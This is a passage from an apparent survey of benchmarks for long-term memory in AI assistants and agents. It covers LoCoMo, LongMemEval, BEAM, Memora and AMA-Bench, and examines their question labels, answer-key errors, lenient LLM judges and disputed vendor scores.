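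The comparison with RAG is less fair, because the best RAG setting gave the model less than a third as much text as Mem0 did. That setting used 256-token chunks, and Chhikara and colleagues never retrieved more than two chunks. They reasoned that more would have covered the whole conversation, which is roughly true of their largest chunks, at 8,192 tokens each, but not of 256-token chunks.

The scores by question type need even more care. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a paper comparing memory evaluations, reports that the labels in common use don't match the questions, and the scores in the Mem0 paper support this. Mem0 scores 67.1 on single-hop questions, 51.2 on multi-hop, 72.9 on open-domain and 55.5 on temporal. Weighted by the question counts of Maharana and colleagues, these scores average 62.1, not the reported 66.9. The average is 66.9 if "single-hop" means the 282 multi-hop questions, "multi-hop"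 means the 96 open-domain ones, and "open-domain" means the 841 single-hop ones. Zep's lead on "open-domain" questions in the Mem0 paper is therefore almost certainly a lead on simple look-ups.

Mem0 seems to have changed its labels since then. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) gives 72.7 for open-domain questions and 92.5 overall. If 841 of the 1,540 questions were still labeled open-domain, the overall score couldn't exceed about 85. The 72.9 from 2025 and the 72.7 from 2026 are therefore for different questions, and their similarity doesn't show a lack of progress.

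#### MemGPT and Letta's files

The Mem0 paper also lists MemGPT, a 2023 system in which the model moves information between its context window and outside storage. The researchers behind MemGPT now run a company called Letta. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta objects that it could find no way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without substantially changing the system's code, and that Mem0 didn't reply when asked how it had done so.

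The Mem0 team probably never ran MemGPT. Their paper lists it among several previously benchmarked methods and gives it no judge score. MemGPT's eight word-overlap scores match those in the A-MEM paper to the second decimal, except that the multi-hop and temporal columns are swapped. If so, Letta's question is one for Xu and colleagues, whose MemGPT runs used 16,977 tokens per question. That is slightly more than a whole conversation, so the model may have had all of it in the prompt and not needed MemGPT's storage.

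Letta then ran its own test in August 2025. It put each conversation in a file and gave GPT-4o mini tools to search by meaning, match exact text and submit an answer. The model had to start with a search and could then run as many more as it needed. It could also rewrite the question, for example turning "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into "Calvin motivation setbacks". Letta reports a score of 74.0 per cent, above Mem0's best published score at the time and about level with the whole-conversation baseline. Letta's software indexes the files for search by meaning, but no model rewrote the conversations as notes. Letta concludes that LoCoMo tests retrieval, and that an agent's skill with search tools matters more than the memory store they search.

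#### Zep's many scores

Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* makes a more specific complaint about the same Mem0 paper. Zep's software is designed for one user and one assistant, but Mem0 had registered both speakers as the user. Mem0 had also added dates to the message text instead of using Zep's field for them. Both are plausible reasons for a low score. The complaint also points to a mismatch between LoCoMo, whose conversations are between two friends, and most memory products, which serve an assistant.

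Zep's own rerun gave 75.1 per cent, after the company corrected an error in a higher figure it first published. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another competitor, says the original claim was 84 per cent and an audit reduced it to 58.4. Zep later announced 80 per cent.

### Scores above 90 per cent

Mem0's leaderboard collects the scores that companies reported for themselves in 2026, along with some that they measured for each other.

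| Company | Its own score | A rival's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1 | |
| ByteRover | 92.2 and 96.1, in different posts | |
| Zep | 94.7 | 75.1 (ByteRover) |
| Mem0 | 92.5 | 66.9 (ByteRover) |
| Dakera | 88.2 | |

Even Mem0's own pages give different scores for Zep. *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) puts it at 80 to 83. Mem0 attributes such gaps mainly to which model answers, which model judges, and whether a second step re-sorts the retrieved passages. It also notes that ByteRover's figure for Mem0 matches an older version of the product. Users have had trouble reproducing Mem0's scores too. According to Hebb Mind, one user got about 20 per cent because Mem0's platform had stamped the memories with the current date instead of the dates in the dataset.

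Mem0's score of 92.5 comes from a version that gives the model about 7,000 tokens per question, four times as many as in 2025. That is equal to 27 per cent of the length of a conversation by Mem0's count, or 42 per cent by Maharana and colleagues' count. Some of the gain may come from showing the model more text.

The human score of 87.9 on LoCoMo measures word overlap and includes the adversarial questions, while the companies report a judge's verdicts and leave those questions out. These results therefore don't show that software now beats people at LoCoMo.

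### Errors in the answer key

The best scores are now about as high as a system could get by answering every question correctly, or higher, because some of the reference answers are wrong. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4 per cent. One names a Ferrari 488 GTB, though the speaker says only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search terms used to find the photo, and no tested system sees those terms. Another gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday", a phrase used on a Thursday. A further 24 questions credit a statement to the wrong speaker. *LazyMem* (2026) separately checked 314 answers and found 19 wrong, almost the same rate.

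If Penfield Labs is right, a perfect system would score about 93.6 per cent under a judge that followed the answer key strictly. Scores of 94.7 and 96.1 must then be partly due to a judge that accepts answers the key contradicts, systems that repeat the key's mistakes, or a different set of questions. Score differences between systems at this level are very weak evidence that one has better memory than another.

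### Lenient judges

Penfield Labs also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and had the usual judge, GPT-4o mini, grade them with the instructions used in published evaluations. The judge rejected about 89 per cent of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that mentioned the right topic and none of the details. A memory system that finds the right session but has lost the facts tends to give this kind of vague answer.

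It is less clear whether leniency changes the order of systems. Chen and colleagues warn that it can, but the direct checks on LoCoMo mostly show stable rankings. In *EvalMem* (2026), replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-4o as the judge moved the average score by at most 0.6 points and left all seven systems in the same order. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compared three methods on 100 questions under four judges of varying strictness, and the same method came first every time. However, both checks changed the judging model, not the leniency of its instructions. Judges can also be too strict. The *LazyMem* audit found that its judge had failed some correct LoCoMo answers and passed no incorrect ones.

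Other scoring choices can matter as much as the judge. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of presenting retrieved material to a model. The fuller version scored 2.0 F1 points higher when the program scored the entire response, but this difference disappeared when it scored only the final answer line. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found a similar problem with retrieval scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of chats with an assistant. The ranking score changed on at least 83 per cent of queries depending on whether credit went to the original remark or to a note derived from it.

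### What LoCoMo still measures

Unlike a needle-in-a-haystack test, LoCoMo tests whether a system can combine remarks scattered over months of conversation. Its multi-hop questions require this, and the evidence for them is harder to retrieve. In the experiments of Maharana and colleagues, a search that returned five turns found the evidence for 68 per cent of single-hop questions but only 35 per cent of multi-hop ones. With fifty turns, the figures were 91 and 73 per cent.

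*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that this is reasoning, not memory, and gives the example "What do Jon and Gina both have in common?" Such questions do reward a stronger answering model, whatever its memory. But an assistant that could recite every remark and never connect two of them would be of little use, so testing memory and reasoning together seems reasonable, provided that every system uses the same model.

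A bigger gap is that most of the questions ask directly for facts. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds cases in which an earlier remark should affect a later answer even though the wording differs. If a user mentions adopting a rescue dog and later asks which pet food to buy, the system has to connect the two without being prompted. Performance on these cases fell quickly as conversations grew longer, while recall of simple facts held up. Penfield Labs points out that the new benchmark keeps all 1,540 old questions, including the 99 with wrong answers.

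LoCoMo also has no questions designed to test updates, as Zep notes. A speaker may change jobs during the conversation, but no question category tests whether a system has replaced the old employer with the new one.

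## LongMemEval, BEAM and Memora: chat histories in which facts change

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests five abilities, including handling facts that change, which LoCoMo leaves out. It also replaces LoCoMo's two friends with a user and an assistant. Two later benchmarks, BEAM and Memora, also use chats between a user and an assistant, but make the history more coherent or the changes more frequent.

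### LongMemEval's questions

| Ability | What the system has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | recall something the user said (70), something the assistant said (56) or a preference (30), each from one session | 156 |
| Multi-session reasoning | count or compare facts from several sessions | 133 |
| Temporal reasoning | use dates in the text or on the sessions | 133 |
| Knowledge updates | give the current version of a fact that changed | 78 |
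| Abstention | recognise that the history doesn't contain the answer | 30 of the above |

Wu and colleagues began with 164 attributes of a person's life, such as pets or commuting. For each one, a language model wrote a background paragraph and proposed questions. Human experts heavily rewrote the questions and kept about one in twenty. They then split each answer into the statements needed to support it, and two models simulated a chat session around each statement. The model playing the user had to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has just bought a car asks about car insurance. The team edited about 70 per cent of these sessions by hand.

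In an invented example of a knowledge-update question, a user asks for help with a monthly budget on 4 May and mentions paying £900 in rent. On 19 May, the user asks for a letter about a broken boiler and adds that the rent has just gone up to £980. On 30 May, in a new session, the user asks how much the rent is. The correct answer is £980. A search for "rent" finds both earlier sessions, so the model needs their dates to choose between them. A system that takes notes has to extract the new figure from a request about a boiler, then replace the old note or mark it as out of date.

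LongMemEval's LLM judge, GPT-4o, fails the answer "£900" but passes "it was £900 and is now £980". That is reasonable, since the second answer is true, but it means LongMemEval doesn't penalize an answer for including outdated facts as long as it also gives the current one.

### Filler sessions

Each question in LongMemEval has its own chat history. Wu and colleagues insert the sessions that contain the evidence (six at most) among unrelated ones. A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and a quarter from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written chats. Language models generated the other half from user attributes that don't conflict with the evidence. The short version, LongMemEval-S, has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question. The long version, LongMemEval-M, has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

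This is a needle-in-a-haystack test with whole conversations as needles. Its length is easy to vary, but the "user" has no consistent life. Half of the filler has nothing to do with this person, and the fact being tested may be the only one that changes. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that chats joined this way change topic abruptly, which makes the pieces easy to tell apart.

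In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) ran the commercial system of that name, which retrieves passages of the original chat, on the same 500 questions at both lengths. The comparison is a useful measure of the filler's effect.

| Question type | Questions | Correct on S | Correct on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, said by user or assistant | 126 | 122 | 123 |
| One session, preference | 30 | 26 | 21 |
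| Knowledge updates | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| Temporal | 133 | 124 | 110 |

Making the history about 14 times as long did not make a single remark harder to find, and it made an update only slightly harder to find. Performance fell mostly on questions that combine sessions or depend on dates. The extra length in LongMemEval-M therefore makes it a harder test of gathering evidence but adds little difficulty to revising a fact.

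Separate histories also make the benchmark slow to run. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that A-Mem, which links notes together, took 215 minutes to build its store for one LongMemEval-S history. At that rate, one GPU would need about 75 days for all 500 histories.

### Whether reading everything is enough

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0 per cent of LongMemEval's questions correctly when it received only the evidence sessions, but 60.6 per cent when it received the full chat history of 115,000 tokens. Taking notes before answering raised its score on the full history to 64.0 per cent. With retrieval, it scored 72.0 per cent on the far longer LongMemEval-M. Wu and colleagues concluded that long-context models struggle without an effective memory mechanism, which was a fair conclusion about the models of 2024.

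Results from 2026 depend heavily on which model answers the questions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a system called StateMem and compares it with the long-context baseline. The other rows in this table come from Zhou and colleagues and from Yadav.

| Answering model | Date of study | Whole history | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, latest 100K tokens only | October 2026 | 22.2 | 78.0 (RAG on the raw chat) |
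| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | August 2026 | 66.6 | 65.6 (StateMem) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, reasoning on | October 2026 | 92.8 | 92.6 (MemStrata) |

The rows use different judges or prompts, so scores are comparable only within a row. The 22.2 is so low that it probably reflects a weakness of Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, more than a limit of long contexts. With Qwen 3.8, MemStrata's advantage is its shorter input, about 23,000 tokens per question instead of 109,000, though it got one fewer answer right. Yadav's company makes MemStrata and used these questions while developing it, so it may score below 92.6 on chats it hasn't seen. Simple word matching with BM25 scored 85.0 under the same token limit.

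### BEAM: conversations written from a plan

Tavakoli and colleagues built BEAM to avoid chat histories made by joining separate sessions together. It has 100 conversations in 19 domains, including coding, mathematics, health and personal finance, with 20 questions about each conversation. The conversations are roughly 100,000, 500,000, 1 million or 10 million tokens long.

A model first writes a plan from a topic, a user profile, a set of relationships and a timeline. The plan divides the story into dated stages, each with a list of events. A second pass adds three items to every stage to create facts to update, contradictory statements and standing instructions. Another model turns the plan into the user's messages, a few items at a time, and an assistant model replies. The simulated user answers the assistant's questions and sometimes asks a follow-up. A chat history of 10 million tokens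 uses ten linked plans. The first three might cover preparations for a trip, the next five the trip itself and the last two its aftermath. Each plan fits what came before and what is due later, so the user can book tickets for the right dates.

Two annotators rated the conversations above 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, realism and depth. They read only samples from the beginning, middle and end, which is understandable because the longest conversations have over 20,000 messages. But this means nobody has checked the longest ones for accidental contradictions, or for details that answer questions meant to be unanswerable.

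Tavakoli and colleagues illustrate the ten abilities with questions that all seem to come from one conversation about investing in property. The scores below are for 1-million-token conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2025 column is for Llama 4 Maverick with LIGHT, the memory system Tavakoli and colleagues propose, and the 2026 column is for MemStrata with Qwen 3.8 27B.

| Ability | Example | 2025 | October 2026 |
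|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | the capital the user first set aside ($50,000) | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge update | the capital allocated now ($60,000) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction resolution | whether the user has ever attended a property webinar | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | how many banks the user considered | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Temporal reasoning | days between the first and last viewings | 0.18 | 0.69 |
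| Event ordering | the order in which ten topics came up | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Summarisation | how the investment plans developed | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Preference following | advice in the methodical style the user prefers | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Instruction following | a budget with the itemised costs the user always wants | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Abstention | advice from a friend that the chat never mentions | 0.44 | 0.58 |

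A system that simply overwrites $50,000 with $60,000 can't pass both of the first two examples. In the trickier webinar question, the user has said both that they have never attended one and that they have, and the ideal answer points out the contradiction and asks which is correct. A system therefore has to accept a later remark about capital but challenge one about webinars, even though the wording of the two remarks doesn't settle which treatment is right. If the user went to a webinar after saying they had never attended one, both statements were true when made, and the later one should count as an update.

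#### BEAM's results by length

A model judge scores most answers against a list of small facts called nuggets, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. For event ordering, the official measure is Kendall's tau-b, which compares how many pairs of events are in the right order with how many are in the wrong one. These are the 2025 averages for Llama 4 Maverick:

| Method | 100K | 500K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
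| Conversation in the prompt | 0.240 | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.104 |
| RAG | 0.323 | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.249 |
| LIGHT | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.266 |

LIGHT combines retrieved exchanges, the latest turns and a scratchpad of running notes, filtered for relevance to the question. It beat RAG with all four models at every length up to 1 million tokens, though not with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 million. Some of its lead may come from giving the model more text, since the RAG baseline retrieved only five exchanges.

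Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that models do worse as conversations lengthen. This holds for some of their models, but Llama 4 Maverick did no worse at 1 million tokens than at 100,000. Its score collapsed at 10 million because it could read only the most recent part of the conversation. Its low score at 100,000 tokens suggests that the questions gave this model more trouble than the length did.

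#### Newer BEAM scores

MemStrata scored 0.738 overall on BEAM-1M, on a sample of 300 of the 700 questions. Yadav scored event ordering with nuggets instead of tau-b. In *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), the same substitution raised another system's overall score by about four points, so MemStrata's score would probably be lower under the official method.

The judge can matter even more. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026), a system called SOMEM, with GPT-6.1 Sol answering, passed 69.3 per cent of BEAM-1M questions when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 84.1 per cent when GPT-6 Sol was. In *EvalMem*, changing the judge on LoCoMo moved average scores by less than a point. BEAM's answers are often long lists or summaries, which leave a judge more room for interpretation, so a BEAM score is of little use unless its judge is named.

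Scores are still modest at 10 million tokens. *Mnemon* (September 2026) reports a score of 51.2 out of 100 for the Mnemon system and scores of 43.3 to 59.8 for eleven others.

### Updates and refusals in practice

Zhou and colleagues compared six note-taking systems with plain retrieval from the raw chat, using the same model, search method and limit of 1,000 retrieved tokens. Plain retrieval did better on updates, even though keeping facts current is one of the main reasons to rewrite a history. On LongMemEval-S updates, the best raw-chat method scored 88.9 and the best note-taking system 79.2. On BEAM-100K, the gap was smaller, at 46.2 to 43.8. One likely reason plain retrieval did better is that a capable model can work out which of two retrieved remarks is current, and LongMemEval's judge doesn't mark an answer wrong for mentioning both.

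*HEAMS* (2026), a November comparison of memory systems, gives a more favourable result. On the same 78 LongMemEval questions, MilaMem scored 82%, but that is only four more correct answers than reading the whole history, which scored 77%. HippoRAG scored 74% and Letta 64%.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, memory systems compare best with raw-chat retrieval on questions they should refuse to answer, leading by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S and by 15 on BEAM-100K. But a high refusal score is weak evidence of good memory. SimpleMem had the best refusal score on LongMemEval-S, yet the lowest overall accuracy of the six systems when run as its designers intended. In *HEAMS*, a control with no memory scored 100 per cent on LongMemEval's abstention questions. As with LoCoMo's adversarial questions, a refusal score is informative only alongside the score on answerable questions.

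### Memora: a penalty for outdated facts

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Recall to Forgetting* that earlier benchmarks rarely test seriously how agents handle changing facts. By their count, 85 per cent of LongMemEval's questions need evidence from no more than two sessions, and no fact changes more than twice. In their benchmark, Memora, the information behind a question changes 2.7 times on average over a week and 14.8 times over a quarter.

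A simulator gives each of ten personas, such as a software engineer or a sales manager, a set of preferences, activities and goals. It then generates a week, a month or a quarter of sessions in which the user adds, updates or deletes items, mixed with small talk. The simulator records the full state after every session, which provides the correct answers. A week averages 155 sessions and a quarter 1,991, or about 22 a day, far more than most people have with an assistant.

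There are three kinds of task. In remembering tasks, the agent reproduces stored items, such as a to-do list. In reasoning tasks, it works something out from stored items, such as how much of a food budget is left. In recommending tasks, it suggests a film or book that fits the user's current tastes.

In one example, an academic mentions planning a conference trip, visiting the library and preparing lecture materials in sessions 18, 23 and 25. The user says the library visit is done in session 29 and the conference planning is done in session 31. When the user asks for the to-do list in session 42, it should include only the lecture materials.

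Uddin and colleagues score such answers with Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

```
FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))
λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)
```

MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the proportion of checks that concern outdated items. The to-do list has one required item and two outdated ones, so λ is 2/3. An answer with only the lecture materials scores 1. Adding the library visit lowers FAA to 1/2 and the score to 2/3, and listing all three items lowers the score to 1/3. An empty answer scores 0, so a system that forgets everything can't do well on this metric, although it can on abstention questions.

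The checks are a little blunt. One tests whether the answer mentions the library visit at all, so a helpful reply that lists the lecture materials and adds that the visit is done could lose marks.

Uddin and colleagues gave four models as much of the raw history as fitted in their context windows. They also tested six memory systems, all of which used GPT-4o mini to answer. Each cell gives the FAMA scores out of 100 for a week, a month and a quarter of history. The four models ran without extended reasoning, which made little difference on average.

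| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26 / 21 / 19 | 50 / 50 / 49 | 6 / 2 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 / 19 / 21 | 44 / 39 / 44 | 7 / 3 / 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20 / 21 / 17 | 45 / 46 / 53 | 7 / 4 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 / 20 / 23 | 55 / 51 / 53 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| A-Mem | 72 / 42 / 41 | 35 / 38 / 35 | 2 / 2 / 5 |
| LangMem | 71 / 42 / 39 | 49 / 44 / 34 | 30 / 14 / 11 |
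| Mem0 | 40 / 21 / 20 | 53 / 36 / 38 | 16 / 0 / 2 |
| MemoBase | 44 / 20 / 15 | 69 / 58 / 46 | 18 / 7 / 1 |
| MemoryOS | 52 / 30 / 25 | 63 / 49 / 44 | 21 / 6 / 6 |
| Nemori | 65 / 44 / 34 | 53 / 46 / 42 | 19 / 0 / 7 |

Every memory system beat every model at remembering over a week, even though GPT-4o mini is much weaker than GPT-5.2. This is some of the better evidence for memory systems in chat. The systems' lead shrank over longer spans, and over a quarter MemoBase did worse than all four models. The models on their own did about as well as the memory systems at recommending, perhaps because many suggestions can suit a user whose general tastes are clear from recent chats. The models date from 2025, so stronger ones might change the comparison.

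The penalty for outdated facts changes some rankings. On month-long histories, MemoryOS and A-Mem include more of the required items than Nemori, but Nemori repeats fewer outdated ones and scores higher than both. The average penalty for the memory systems grew from 18 points on week-long histories to 30 on quarter-long ones, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. It shrank for the models, but only because more of the old material fell outside their context windows.

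Uddin and colleagues examined 75 errors, 25 by the best memory system on each task. More of these errors came from incomplete retrieval than from stale facts. Retrieving only some of the items caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 errors in recommending.

### Facts about a user, but not the results of actions

On the five axes, the three benchmarks are fairly close together:

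| Axis | LongMemEval | BEAM | Memora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction paradigm | user and assistant; questions afterwards | user and assistant; questions afterwards | user and assistant; questions afterwards |
| Content source | synthetic, with some real chats as filler | synthetic | synthetic |
| Horizon length | 115K or 1.5M tokens | 100K to 10M tokens | 155 to 1,991 sessions |
| Representation type | language | language, some code and mathematics | language |
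| Memory organisation | mostly unrelated sessions | one planned conversation | sessions that revise a shared state |

These benchmarks are good tests of whether a system recalls facts about a user and their preferences, tracks changes to them and declines to answer when it lacks the information. But *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact somebody stated in the conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can infer patterns in how the user behaves.

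The bigger gap for agents is that the assistant in these chats only talks. In Memora, it offers to add the library visit to a to-do list, but the list doesn't exist outside the conversation, so the update can't fail the way the edit to the locked backup file did. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a system remembers a tool's output, or the order and effects of its own actions. BEAM's event-ordering task covers only the order of topics in a chat. LongMemEval's 56 questions about the assistant's own words come closest, but another model wrote those words, and MemStrata answered all 56 correctly.

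The assistant's side of a chat can matter little to the score. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a baseline that searched only the user's messages scored 55.9 on BEAM-100K, against 56.0 for searching both sides, though it lost six points on LongMemEval-S. In an agent's log, keeping only the user's messages would leave little more than the original task. LongMemEval-V2, the 2026 successor, uses the records of web agents instead of chats, and benchmarks such as MERIT test whether an updated fact changes what an agent does.

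## AMA-Bench: questions about the log of one agent's task

The assistant in LongMemEval, BEAM and Memora only talks, whereas the agents in AMA-Bench click links, run commands and edit files. AMA-Bench still tests memory by asking questions afterwards. Zhao and colleagues found that most existing memory systems did worse on these logs than a model that read as much of the log as fitted in its prompt. That finding has held up fairly well, but there is weaker support for their explanation that the design of the memory system matters more than the strength of the model.

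### How a trajectory differs from a chat log

Unlike a chat log, which is mostly sentences, a trajectory is mostly text that programs produced, such as tables, JSON, web-page code, database queries and error messages. In one of AMA-Bench's logs, an agent on the software site GitLab clicks on "6170" and then on "7798". These numbers identify links on the page at that moment, and an embedding captures little about them.

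The bigger difference is that actions have effects. A user who mentions a rent increase doesn't cause it by mentioning it, but an agent that edits a file changes what it will find there later. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O*, a rule *P* for how actions change the state, and a reward *r*. One step looks like this:

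```
s' ~ P(· | s, a)      the action a moves the environment from state s to s'
o  ~ O(s')            the agent receives an observation of s'
```

"Markov" means that the new state depends only on the current state and the action, so the environment needs no record of the past. The agent does need a record, because its observations may not show the whole state. In the backup example, the state includes the time stored in backup.conf. After the edit at step 30, that time is 03:30, but the agent can't tell this from the observation, which is blank.

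Chats can also have a hidden state. Memora's simulator maintains a to-do list for each conversation, but the user states every change to it, so a system can do well by recording those statements. In an agent's trajectory, the system often has to infer the change from an action and its result.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that trajectories are dense with objective information, while chats are full of small talk. This is true of some logs, but trajectories also contain filler. In one of their own examples, an agent tries 18 times to put a lampshade on a table. AMA-Agent, the memory system they propose, deliberately discards page-layout code and boilerplate error text. But a system can't easily recognise filler in advance, since 18 failed attempts look redundant until somebody asks how often the agent tried.

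In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues gave Mem0 a short self-introduction by a man called John, and it extracted four facts: his name, his liking for pizza, his job as a software engineer and his dog Max. But it extracted nothing from 15 steps of a simulated household robot's log, in which the robot looks round a room, goes to "toilet 1" and sees "soapbottle 2" there.

This is only one pair of inputs, and it suggests a problem with Mem0's default instructions more than with note-taking in general. Under those instructions, the model extracts lasting facts about people and things, and a log of movements has few. AMA-Agent also uses a language model to write notes, but instructs it to copy commands, file paths, numbers and error messages word for word. Zhao and colleagues say Mem0 can do significantly better on logs when it stores the raw text and skips extraction, though they give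 no figure.

### What the logs and questions contain

The main part of AMA-Bench has 208 trajectories and 2,496 questions in six domains.

| Domain | Source of the logs | Logs | Questions | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Spider 2.0 | 51 | 612 | 22 | 6,049 |
| Games | mostly GPT-5.1 | 30 | 360 | 150 | 14,909 |
| Software engineering | Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified | 36 | 432 | 103 | 19,296 |
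| Household tasks | expert demonstrations for ALFWorld | 30 | 360 | 130 | 26,306 |
| Web tasks | GPT-4.1 on WebArena | 31 | 372 | 25 | 34,265 |
| Open-ended tool use | GPT-5 on GAIA | 30 | 360 | 41 | 288,651 |
| All | | 208 | 2,496 | 73 | 57,506 |

Few of these logs are close to the overall average of 57,506 tokens. The open-ended tool-use logs contain 72 per cent of the tokens but only 14 per cent of the questions. The other 178 logs, which cover five of the six domains, average about 18,500 tokens, roughly the length of a LoCoMo conversation. Length is therefore not the main reason AMA-Bench is hard for memory systems in those five domains.

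Annotators with research experience in language-model agents wrote twelve questions for each log, and a second annotator checked them. The examples below come from the GitLab log, in which the agent is asked to star the eight most-starred repositories but fails.

| Type | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 839 | When does the page title first show a garbled search term, and why? | Step 15, because the agent typed without clearing the search box |
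| Causal inference | 596 | Why couldn't keyword search reproduce the "Most stars" order? | Only the Explore page offers that order |
| State updating | 647 | How did the number of matching users change between steps 14 and 21? | It rose from 0 to 1 |
| State abstraction | 414 | Which loop near the end was redundant? | Steps 26 and 29, which clicked the same link with no change in between |

The question types overlap, since the recall example is also about a cause. The evidence is well spread out through the log. In a sample of 720 questions, 63 per cent of the evidence lay in the middle three-fifths of the log, and when a question needed several pieces, they were on average 16 steps apart.

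Some questions need many more steps than that. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asks how often an agent took each kind of action. Qwen3-32B was given all 150 steps and still miscounted five of the eight kinds. Yang and colleagues also tested a system that shows the model original steps from the log, and estimated for 804 questions how many events each answer combined. The system answered 77.1 per cent of questions correctly when the answer combined five or fewer events, but only 10.0 per cent when it combined more than a hundred. Better storage would not fix this, because the model already has the steps and fails to count them, whereas a short program can count them easily.

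#### Synthetic logs and their answer key

AMA-Bench also has 1,200 synthetic questions, 240 for each of five log lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. The logs come from two simulators: TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and BabyAI, in which an agent moves coloured objects between rooms on a grid. Each simulator has access to the full state of its world, so it can compute a good sequence of actions, mix in random ones, lengthen the log by making the world bigger, and produce questions and answers without human help.

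Automatic answers aren't always right, however. Three of the eight synthetic examples that Zhao and colleagues print look wrong or incomplete:

- A BabyAI question asks which object disappears from view. The reference answer is "Walls border the area", a fragment of the room description that the program seems to have mistaken for an object.
- A TextWorld question asks whether the agent can drop a keycard. The reference answer is no, because the agent is carrying nothing, yet the state description in the question seems to put the keycard in the agent's inventory.
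- Another TextWorld question asks for the frequency of every action over 80 steps. The counts in the reference answer add up to 73, and the list omits "go north" and "eat tiny loaf of bread", both of which occur in the log.

Eight examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but low scores on the synthetic questions may partly reflect mistakes of this kind.

### Scores on the real logs

Zhao and colleagues published these results in 2026 and mostly tested models from 2025. Each score is the percentage of answers that the LLM judge accepted.

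| System | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading the log | 77.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, reading the log | 69.5 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.4 | 67.8 |
| *With Qwen3-32B:* | | | | | |
| AMA-Agent | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| Reading the log, cut to fit | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
| EMem | 46.3 | 49.3 | 45.1 | 34.2 | 46.1 |
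| MemoRAG | 47.1 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 36.6 | 46.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| Dense retrieval | 48.4 | 49.7 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Mem0 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| MEM1 | 11.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

With Qwen3-32B, every memory system before AMA-Agent scored below the long-context baseline. AMA-Agent beat that baseline by 5.4 points overall, with a lead of under a point on recall and about ten points each on causal inference and state abstraction. By September 2026, two systems using the same model had overtaken it on AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard*, VeraKV at 64.8 per cent and HybridFocus at 62.5.

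*Compact-Memory LLM Agents via Online Max-Member Clustering and Atom-Aware Packing* (2026) tested a control that had no memory of the log, and it scored 16.9 per cent on AMA-Bench. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with the lowest scores is rough, but Mem0 seems to add only a little to what a model can guess from the question, and MEM1 seems to add nothing.

The marking of weak answers may also be unreliable. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) describes a small pilot with several memory systems in which a second judge disagreed with the original on 59 of 193 answers. The second judge failed its own reliability check, so it's unclear which judge was at fault.

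#### Whether the model or the memory system is the bottleneck

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the design of the memory system. Their main evidence is that replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B raised scores by only 3.8 points on average, while scores for different memory systems differed by as much as 45 points. But the 3.8-point gain comes from comparing two models in one family. When models read the logs directly, without a memory system, scores range from 41.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 72.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, a gap of 31 points. GPT-5.2's score is also 15 points higher than that of AMA-Agent with Qwen3-32B.

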